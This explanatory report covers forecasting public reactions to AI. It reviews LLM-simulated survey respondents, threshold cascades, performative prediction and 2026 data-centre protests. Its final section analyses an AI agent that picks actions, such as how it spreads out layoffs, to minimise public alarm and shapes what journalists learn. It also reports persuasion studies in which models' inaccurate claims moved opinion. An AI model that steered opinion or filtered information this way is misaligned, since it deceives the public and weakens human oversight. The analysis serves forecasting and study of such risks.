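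In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt the personas of US survey participants and rate how warmly they felt toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, and the relationships between people's traits and their ratings were often wrong. Small changes in the prompt altered the results, and so did running the same prompt three months later.

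Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of experiments, which is closer to what a forecaster of reactions needs. For their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they collected 70 US survey experiments with 476 measured effects. They used the model to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the text used in each experiment. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

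For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model to simulate their answers. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched participants' General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as participants repeated them. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that matches 68% of them scores 85%.

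### Are averages easier to simulate than individuals?

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran an unusually broad test of digital twins. They built each twin from a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The topics included politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm. Most of the results came from GPT-4.1, and newer models did not do clearly better.

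The later version of Park and colleagues' study, which uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, allows a similar comparison. The table shows accuracy for individuals and for averages, with the error in the average measured in standard deviations of the human answers.

| Simulation | Accuracy for individuals | Typical error in the average |
|--|--|--|
| Peng and colleagues, digital twins | correlation of 0.20 | 0.35 |
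| Park and colleagues, demographics only | 60.4% of answers matched | 0.31 |
| Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys | 72.8% of answers matched | 0.16 |

In Park and colleagues' study, always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of individual answers, so a demographic description added almost no accuracy beyond that. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

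The twins simulated averages more accurately than individuals, but averaging reduced the error much less than it would have if individual errors had cancelled out. With a correlation of 0.20, even correcting the twins' average and spread would reduce the typical error for one person by only about 2%, leaving it close to one standard deviation. The error in the average was about a third of a standard deviation. With about 700 participants in each of the 19 studies, it would have been about 0.04 standard deviations if the twins' errors had been independent.

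The simulated respondents share the remaining error because a single model produces all their answers, so its mistakes shift those answers together. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of their twins was about as accurate as the average of ten real people.

Some of these shared mistakes matter particularly for forecasting reactions to AI. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly, so they could miss a public reaction based on a mistaken belief.

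### How accurate the newest models are

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a simulator's accuracy as a number of human respondents, which is easier to interpret. A simulator is worth r respondents if its typical error equals that of a poll of r randomly chosen people. This gives r = V/G, where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the simulator's average squared error.

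In one study, sixteen models from six developers predicted the results of 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. Their accuracy ranged from that of a poll of 7 people to that of a poll of 49. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, polls of those sizes have typical errors of about 19 and 7 percentage points. The best models are useful for a rough guess, but a poll of 1,000 people has a typical error of only 1.6 points.

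Combining models hardly helps, because they make largely the same mistakes. The best combination of all sixteen was as accurate as a sample of 50 real respondents, compared with 49 for the best model alone. Having a model simulate a panel of sixteen personas was also not consistently more accurate than asking the same model for the percentages directly.

Giving the model real survey results helps much more. On a set of weekly US polls, the strongest model's predictions were about as informative as answers from 31 respondents, and this rose to about 50 when the prompt included the real results of half the survey's other questions. When predicting a subgroup, such as one age group, the model was as informative as 27 respondents on its own and 163 when given the result for the whole population.

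A forecaster can also average a simulation with a small poll, weighting each by the number of real respondents it is worth. If a poll of 100 people finds 60% and a simulator worth 49 respondents predicts 50%, the combined estimate is (100×60 + 49×50)/149, or about 57%.

These figures are averages over many questions. On older surveys, the tenth of questions that the best model predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error, and the models did worse on countries poorly represented online. A question about an unprecedented AI event could easily fall in that worst tenth.

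### Why a good correlation can hide the wrong size

A simulation can rank reactions well and still get their size wrong, as happened with the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version of their study since published in *Nature*, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three texts move opinion by 1, 2 and 5 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 10, the correlation is still 1.

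A model can exaggerate effects by giving every persona its most likely answer. Suppose that 45% of a group want an AI system shut down before an accident and 55% want it shut down afterwards. The most likely answer for each member changes from no to yes. If every persona gives that answer, the simulated share jumps from 0% to 100%, although the real share rises by only 10 percentage points. This also removes the variety within the group, since personas with the same description all agree.

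Asking for percentages reduces this problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated and real distributions using a measure that is 0 when they are identical. In one set of tests, prompts that asked for the whole distribution scored 0.011 to 0.023, while another style scored 0.056 to 0.090.

Too little variety in simulated answers also inflates Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, because d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In Park and colleagues' richest simulations, answers to survey questions varied 0.87 times as much as real ones, which would inflate d by about 15%. But in five experiments, the same simulations exaggerated d by a median factor of 4.9. If answers in the experiments varied too little by a similar amount, most of the exaggeration must have come from overly large differences between the groups'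 averages. The simulated effects still had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones.

A forecaster could try to correct for this by dividing predicted effects by the usual exaggeration, but the right divisor depends on the method. It was about 2 for GPT-4 in one collection of experiments and 4.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 in another, much smaller one. The forecaster should calculate the divisor from past experiments that resemble the case, using the same model and prompts.

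Most of these tests compare simulated answers with survey answers, so a simulator can pass them and still fail to predict when people will act differently from what they say. In Park and colleagues' study, participants also played games for real money. None of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than using the average choice as the prediction, and adding interviews did not help. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports more success with real behaviour, with 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, though its method was weaker on complex social issues such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas.

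### Checks to run before using a simulation

**A model should be tested on events that happened after its training ended.** On an old survey, it may repeat results that were in its training data. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the strongest model was as informative as 345 respondents on questions from the widely published General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. Similarly, Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed the default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. To test a model on reactions to AI, a forecaster should find an incident that happened after training ended, with polls before and after it. The prompt should describe the incident and include the earlier poll, and the model should have no access to the web.

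A useful baseline for simulated respondents is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the last poll result will hold. Bang and colleagues tested both on 44 questions that a weekly US poll had repeated within five weeks. The earlier result was as accurate as a survey of 286 respondents, while the models were as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86. Averaging the models' forecasts with the earlier result improved on it by at most 1%. By the same measure, the no-change forecast for Pew's question about concern over AI has been as accurate as a survey of more than 1,000 respondents since 2023, but only about 60 over the whole series, which includes the jump in concern after ChatGPT's release.

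The no-change forecast assumes that an event will have no effect. Suppose an incident raises concern by 5 points. The no-change forecast is off by 5 points, and so is a model that doubles the effect and predicts 10. A model that exaggerates the effect by a factor of 4.9 is off by almost 20 points. So a simulation with an excellent correlation can be much less accurate than the no-change forecast.

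Bang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made little difference to average accuracy, but it can still change the answer to a particular question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which simulated the vaccine attitudes of 340 people, reports that a change can improve predictions for individuals while making the predicted distribution for the group less accurate. Forecasters should therefore judge prompts by how accurately they predict the quantity of interest. They should also write several equally reasonable prompts, reverse the order of the answer options, and run the simulation both with personas and by asking for percentages. If the predicted rise in concern varies from 3 to 15 points across these versions, the forecast's range should be at least that wide.

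Agreement between different models is only weak evidence that their predictions are accurate. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

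## Checking whether reactions could cascade or respond to the forecast

A forecaster can know exactly what an AI system has done and still misjudge the public's reaction. People may copy each other, so that a few early reactions determine how many more follow. They may also change their behaviour in response to the forecast.

### How one person can decide the size of a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled cascades of copying by giving each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

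Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter. The riot would end there, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

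The general rule is

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The cascade stops when r = F(r).

The evenly spaced thresholds make the example look contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25%. As the standard deviation of the thresholds rises to about 12.2 points, the share of people who end up rioting climbs slowly to about 6%, then jumps to nearly 100% just above that point. Even if a pollster got 1,000 people to report their thresholds accurately, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 0.3 points. Near the jump, an error that size could lead a forecaster to predict 6% when the true figure is nearly 100%, or the reverse.

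Luck also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so no riot starts. About another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so that person riots alone. Two cities with identical attitudes could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

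Granovetter's imaginary crowds do not show how often a real public is this close to a tipping point. In computer simulations that gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd in which everyone had originally rioted usually produced just one rioter, and the crowd with the missing threshold rarely produced more than ten.

### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, he argued that people who fear punishment pretend to support a government they dislike. He called this *preference falsification*. As private discontent grows, people need to see fewer others protesting before they join in, but nobody can observe the change. A small event can then set off an unexpected cascade of protest.

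A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Kuran reports that only 5% said yes, while 76% said it had completely surprised them. Although these people knew their own opinions, they had not known how many others shared them.

Kuran concluded that observers may be able to tell that a government is vulnerable but cannot say when it will fall. Similarly, on a smaller scale, employees who dislike an AI system might praise it in front of their managers until a few colleagues refuse to use it. A forecaster who relied on what employees said in meetings would expect no trouble.

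### Running history eight times

Cascades are hard to study because history happens only once. The online experiment *Music Lab*, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), got around this by creating several histories at the same time. Its 14,341 participants, mostly users of a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

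In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people chose songs without knowing what anyone else had downloaded. The rest were split among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, while the second listed the most downloaded songs first in the eight worlds.

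In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people choosing independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, and a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the download counts were harder to ignore.

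Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

Social influence had much less effect on the total number of downloads. People who could see others' choices downloaded an average of 1.2 songs in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second, compared with 1.1 and 1.5 for people who could not. By analogy, it may be easier to forecast how many people will complain about AI this year than which incident they will complain about.

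### How well can models predict a cascade?

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people would share posts on Twitter. They had far more data than most forecasters, including the past success of the same user and of identical content, but their best models explained less than half of the variance in cascade size.

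They also simulated cascades on an artificial network. Predictions could be much better if the forecaster had perfect knowledge of the system, but even small errors in estimating a post's quality made them much worse. This suggests that collecting more data would help only up to a point.

Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study in which average cascade sizes were much easier to predict than individual ones. The study's model explained only about 34% of the variance in the size of individual cascades, but its average predictions matched average outcomes almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98. The model could predict which kinds of post would spread further on average, but not how far a particular post would spread.

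Forecasts also improve a lot once a cascade has begun and forecasters can use its early results, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". For example, a film's first weekend is a good guide to its total sales. Peeking comes too late to help decide whether to release a film or an AI system, but it does help in deciding how to respond to the reaction.

### When a published forecast can still come true

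In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes what people do, which makes it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that forecasters can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

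Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the result with a drawing of a square. The published forecast runs along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the outcome it causes runs up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every forecast that comes true. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, because it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Any point where they touch is a *fixed point*, a forecast equal to the outcome it causes.

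The argument needs two conditions. The outcome must have a minimum and a maximum, and it must respond to the forecast without sudden jumps.

Suppose 45% of a campaign group's members would attend a protest if nobody published a forecast. If a forecaster publishes F% and everyone believes it, turnout is (60 − 0.5F)%, because some members stay home when they expect a large crowd. If only half the members believe it, the other half behave as if there were no forecast. The table gives the resulting turnout in percent.

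| Published forecast | Turnout if everyone believes it | Turnout if half believe it |
|--|--|--|
| 20 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 42 | 39 | 42 |
| 60 | 30 | 37.5 |

If a forecaster publishes the private estimate of 45% and everyone believes it, turnout will be 37.5%. The correct forecast to publish is 40%, because turnout will then match it. But publishing that forecast also lowers turnout by five points, and nobody could tell this from the forecaster's record.

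If only half the members believe the forecast, the correct figure is 42%. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters must therefore know how widely people will believe them, along with everything else that affects the response. Forecasters may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists.

It is especially hard to find a forecast that stays correct after people respond to it when they copy what they expect others to do. If turnout rises by 0.9 points for every point added to the forecast, a one-point error in estimating the part of turnout that doesn't depend on the forecast shifts the calculated forecast by ten points.

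There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose the people in Granovetter's crowd with the missing threshold respond to a forecast of how many will riot as they would to seeing that many rioters. If they believed a forecast that one person would riot, it would come true, and so would a forecast that all 100 would. Knowing everyone's threshold isn't enough to predict the outcome, because the outcome also depends on which forecast people hear.

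Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Forecasts that are accurate because they steer people

Machine learning researchers now study forecasts that affect their own targets under the name *performative prediction*, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues formally defined in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. In performative prediction, the distribution of the data, D(θ), depends on the model's settings θ, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on data from D(θ).

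This gives two different standards for a good model.

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data it produces.
- It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a smaller performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it produces itself.

For example, suppose the chance of a run on a bank always equals the published forecast, because depositors believe it. A forecaster who always publishes 50% is perfectly calibrated. The forecast is also stable, since 50% is the best forecast when a run has a 50% chance of happening. But a forecaster who always publishes 0% is right every time, because no runs happen. The second forecaster has *steered* depositors toward an outcome that is easy to predict.

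Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters who can randomise their forecasts can always find calibrated ones efficiently, even when people's response to a forecast jumps suddenly. But these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

This guarantee can be weak when the response to a forecast jumps suddenly. Suppose the police ban a march if its forecast turnout reaches 50%. Turnout is 20% if they ban it and 70% if they don't, so no single forecast can come true. If a forecaster publishes 49% six times in ten and 50% the other four, the average forecast is 49.4% and the average turnout is 50%. The averages almost match, even though every forecast is off by either 21 or 30 points.

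Repeated forecasts can sometimes find a fixed point by trial and error. In the protest example, a forecaster who starts with 60% and then always publishes the last turnout would next publish 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, approaching 40%. If turnout fell by more than one point for each point of the forecast, the swings would grow instead. Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for models that developers repeatedly retrain. The models stabilize if the data respond weakly enough to them and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

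### Do people change their choices because of AI predictions?

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people act differently when they think an AI has predicted their choice. Their four experiments, with 1,305 people, were based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. The researchers did not say how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

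In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar by taking only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided the contents. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and about 15% with a random process. In the third, which used imaginary situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants played five rounds and learned the result after each one. For some, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others, it always predicted that they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last because people adapted to its fixed predictions.

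Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise in accuracy also has a simple explanation. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, so people had a good reason to start taking Box A as well. Some of the effect remained even then, since 31% took only Box B in the final round, about twice as many as with a random process.

The experiments involved predictions about one person's choice when money was at stake. A forecast that 60% of the public will oppose an AI system does not predict what any particular person will do, so it could have a much smaller effect. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab, provides better evidence on group forecasts. Researchers reversed the displayed popularity of the songs for some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversed ranking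 as a whole did not become real, partly because the best songs regained their popularity.

### Checks to make before publishing

People are more likely to copy one another's reactions if they can see them and if acting becomes safer or easier as more people join. For example, someone who signs an online petition sees a running count of signatures, but someone who cancels a subscription at home usually doesn't see anyone else cancelling. When copying is likely, a forecaster should give separate probabilities to a small reaction and a large one. If turnout is equally likely to be 6% or 100%, the average of 53% matches neither outcome.

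**Are private and public views far apart?** A *list experiment* can help measure the gap. Researchers ask one group how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and ask another group the same about those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would refuse to use the AI system if my colleagues did". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% agree with the sensitive one. If only 25% say so when asked directly, many people are hiding their views. The method needs large groups, because even with 1,000 people in each and a standard deviation of one statement, the standard error of the 40% estimate is about 4.5 percentage points.

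**Will the forecast reach the people it concerns?** If so, the forecaster can show different versions of it to randomly chosen groups and ask what they would do. This gives a rough estimate of how the response depends on the forecast, though people often do less than they say they will. Even a private forecast can change the reaction, because a client may act on it. For example, a company that is privately told to expect protests might cancel its plans, and the protests would then not happen.

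### The protests against data centres

Opposition to AI data centres in the United States spread quickly in 2026. Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, reports 142 protests in 42 states on a single day in July. By then, more than 300 cities, towns and counties had banned large data centres or paused their construction, according to one count. People at companies, rather than an opaque AI, chose where to build, so the case tests only whether the crowd's reaction was predictable.

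People could see one another's reactions. In Coweta County, Georgia, a resident who learned of a data centre planned behind her home started a Facebook group that grew to more than 8,000 members. *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans* (Brill, 2026) describes a residents' group in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that warned neighbouring towns and won bans there. In *Your Town or City Can Be the Next* (Common Dreams, 2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, urges other towns to copy its five-year pause.

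This doesn't prove that copying caused most of the bans. In *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, Thomae (2026) reports that places of all sizes in North Carolina were blocking data centres as AI increased demand for them. Towns facing the same building boom might have acted at about the same time without hearing of each other. A ban could also send developers to the next town, giving it a new reason to pass its own. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare towns near a recent ban with towns further away that had received similar proposals.

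People's private and public views seem similar. A Reuters poll in June found only 14% of Americans were comfortable with a data centre being built nearby, so opponents had little reason to hide their opinion. But people may have underestimated how many of their neighbours agreed with them or were willing to act. In Kenilworth, the group's founder said residents did not know about the data centre until construction had started.

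A published forecast could push the outcome in either direction. If a newspaper predicted that a county would ban data centres, the prediction might encourage campaigners and make officials feel safer voting for a ban. But the developer might spend more on lobbying, or withdraw its proposal and make a ban unnecessary. Without evidence on the size of these effects, a forecaster can't assume that they cancel out.

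Individual decisions can be close. Coweta County's board approved its data centre by three votes to two, so one member could have changed the result. If all the Facebook group's members lived in the county, they made up about 5% of its 160,000 residents. A poll of residents could have measured opposition accurately without showing how the board would vote.

### What remains predictable when timing does not

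Granovetter noted that the expected number of large riots is sometimes calculable even when the outcome of each incident isn't. If each incident in a city has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, ten incidents will produce one large riot on average, with a 35% chance of producing none.

The same reasoning applies to data centres. Suppose 400 towns receive proposals next year and each has a 25% chance of passing a ban. The expected total is 100. If the towns decide independently, the typical error is about 9. If they copy each other or respond to a shared cause, so that their decisions have a correlation of 0.05, the typical error rises to about 40. A forecaster could still confidently predict dozens of bans, but could not be confident that the total would be close to 100 and could not say which towns would pass them.

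Longer deadlines also help, because campaigners who lose one close vote can try again. Forecasts of private opinion are usually safer still, since a person can oppose a data centre without waiting for anyone else. But Annenberg's surveys found that local opposition rose by 12 points in four months, so even private opinion can shift too quickly for a no-change forecast.

In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that opposition to data centres would take the US "by storm" and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this as partly correct. Data centres had become a campaign issue and their critics had won primaries, but the assessment came out before anyone could know the issue's effect on the November results. Even after an election, it is hard to show that one issue decided it, so the spread of opposition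 was a better thing to forecast than its effect on who won.

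## When the agent is trying to shape the reaction

The methods described so far treat an AI system's action as a random draw from a list of plausible actions. This assumption fails if the system can also predict reactions and prefers some to others. It will then choose an action because of the reaction it expects, and the typical reaction to past actions becomes a poor guide to the next one.

Suppose past layoffs of 1,000 drivers raised public concern about AI by three points on average, with a range of zero to six points depending on where and when the layoffs happened. An AI system that runs a parcel network must now lay off 1,000 drivers. If it plans the layoffs without regard to public opinion, three points is a sensible forecast. If it is trying to avoid alarm, it will look for the plan that causes the least, so the forecast should be closer to zero.

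The chosen action may also be unlike anything in the record. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, uses the term *extremal Goodhart* for cases where strong selection picks out options beyond the range in which a known correlation held. A forecaster who knows how concern has varied with the number of layoffs can't assume that relationship will hold when an agent is searching for exceptions to it.

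### How much an agent gains by selecting

Suppose the responses to an agent's plausible actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the options are independent of one another and that the agent foresees the response to each one exactly. The best of n options will then beat the average response by

gain = σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the responses and m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

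*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives m(n) as about 2.51 for 100 options, so the gain is 12.5 points. A forecaster who assumed a random action would have put the chance of a response at least that high at only about 0.6%. For 10,000 options, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 3.86, or 19 points. Returns diminish quickly, and an agent would need about two million options to double the gain from 100.

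Each assumption affects the result. Real responses have limits, so if no action available to the agent would move opinion by more than eight points, a longer search can't produce a larger shift. But if a few rare actions have enormous effects, the gain could be much larger than the normal distribution implies.

The options may also be variations on one plan, so people's responses to them will be correlated. The agent can then select only on the part of the response that differs between options, and with a correlation of ρ, its gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). If the correlation is 0.9, choosing the best of 100 options gains about 4 points instead of 12.5.

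If people respond mainly to coarse features, the agent's ability to shape their reaction is limited too. If the parcel system has to lay off 1,000 drivers whatever it does, and the remaining details change the reaction by a standard deviation of only 1 point, then choosing the best of 100 plans gains 2.5 points. To gain much more, the agent has to change something that people notice, such as the number of layoffs.

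### When the agent's own forecasts are noisy

An agent that predicts reactions imperfectly will partly select for its own mistakes. Let r be the correlation between its forecasts and the actual responses. If its errors are normally distributed and independent of the responses, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, implies that

gain = σ × m(n) × r

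For example, suppose the agent's errors have the same standard deviation as the responses, 5 points. Its forecasts then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the highest of 100 forecasts averages 17.7 points. But only half the variance in the forecasts comes from real differences between the options, so the average response to the option with the highest forecast is only 8.9 points, half the forecast. Here r is 0.71.

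The table gives the gain in points for different numbers of options.

| Number of options | r = 1 | r = 0.71 | r = 0.3 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 13.6 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 17.2 | 7.3 |

The gap between the predicted 17.7 points and the actual 8.9 is an example of the *optimizer's curse*. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, traces it to the same cause as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the most. A capable agent can avoid disappointment by scaling down its forecasts, but this doesn't recover the lost gain.

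Stronger selection can even make the result worse. Gao and colleagues trained small language models to predict the scores that a larger model, standing in for human judges, would give to written answers. They then selected answers with high predicted scores. As they selected more strongly, the true scores rose at first and later fell. Independent, normally distributed prediction errors could not have caused the fall, so the errors must have followed some other pattern. Similarly, an agent that used a flawed model of the public to search very hard for a popular action might choose an unpopular one.

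### Why the forecaster needs to know the agent's goal

Selection makes the reaction easier to predict for someone who knows what the agent wants. The response to a random action has a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with about 2.1 for the best of 100 actions. The table shows the best forecast and its typical error, assuming the agent has perfect foresight and 100 options.

| What the forecaster knows about the agent | Best forecast | Typical error |
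|--|--|--|
| It doesn't care about the response | 0 | 5.0 |
| It wants the highest response | +12.5 | 2.1 |
| It wants either the highest or the lowest, with equal probability | 0 | 12.7 |

A forecaster who knows that the agent wants the highest response can predict the response more accurately than if the agent didn't care, even without knowing which action it will take. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, in which the outcome the agent is steering is public opinion. But a forecaster who doesn't know which way the agent is steering does much worse than before. With noisier foresight (r = 0.71), the best forecast when the goal is known is 8.9 points, with a typical error of 3.8.

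The forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how many options the agent considers, because the gain grows slowly with the number of options. Mistaking 100 options for 10,000 would put the forecast off by about seven points, while getting the direction wrong would put it off by 25.

An agent's past behaviour may not be enough to reveal its goal, so it also helps to ask who would benefit from a change in opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is selecting for approval, with 100 options and r = 0.71, and an 80% chance that approval doesn't affect its choice. The forecast should rise by 1.8 points, and its typical error should widen from 5 points to 6.

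### Choosing which features people see

An agent may also be able to influence what people know about its actions. An AI that runs a parcel network might write the company's reports, answer customers' questions and brief journalists. It could lay off 1,000 drivers in a single day, or 20 a week in different towns for a year. The total is nearly the same, but only the single-day layoff would be likely to make the national news.

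David Rand, a senior author on two large studies of AI persuasion, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments based on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

People would still respond to coarse features, but to the ones the agent let them see. The forecaster may be relying on the same filtered information, so a category such as "at least three national newspapers reported ten or more deaths" becomes less useful if the agent can affect what newspapers learn. The agent would rarely have complete control, though. Drivers, for example, know when they have lost their jobs and can tell reporters.

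### How far conversations with AI move opinion

Researchers have mostly studied persuasion through conversation, which is only one way an agent could influence the public. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three UK experiments with 76,977 responses on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

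A typical conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions raised it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded, but about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

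Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Most of the effect came from arguments that would push many people in the same direction, as the Mule does in Asimov's stories, so a forecaster can't assume that the effects of persuasion will cancel out across a large group.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested picking the best of several options in their experiments. They trained a model on earlier conversations to predict changes in opinion, and used it to choose among 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models but only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones, possibly because the commercial models' replies were too similar for selection to help much. Both gains were far smaller than the one in the example with a standard deviation of 5 points.

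In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Brief conversations with AI moved people toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the US, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Nature Asia cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real campaigns.

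*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

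Coaching from the AI that had beaten the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Participants were also poor at recognising false claims. Their sense that they had been lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Attitudes and actions

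AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested eight real petitions on 14,779 UK adults. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website.

But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes the most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05. An agent that wanted signatures but selected for predicted attitudes would have an r close to zero in the formula for noisy foresight, and would gain almost nothing by selecting. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among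 those who already had.

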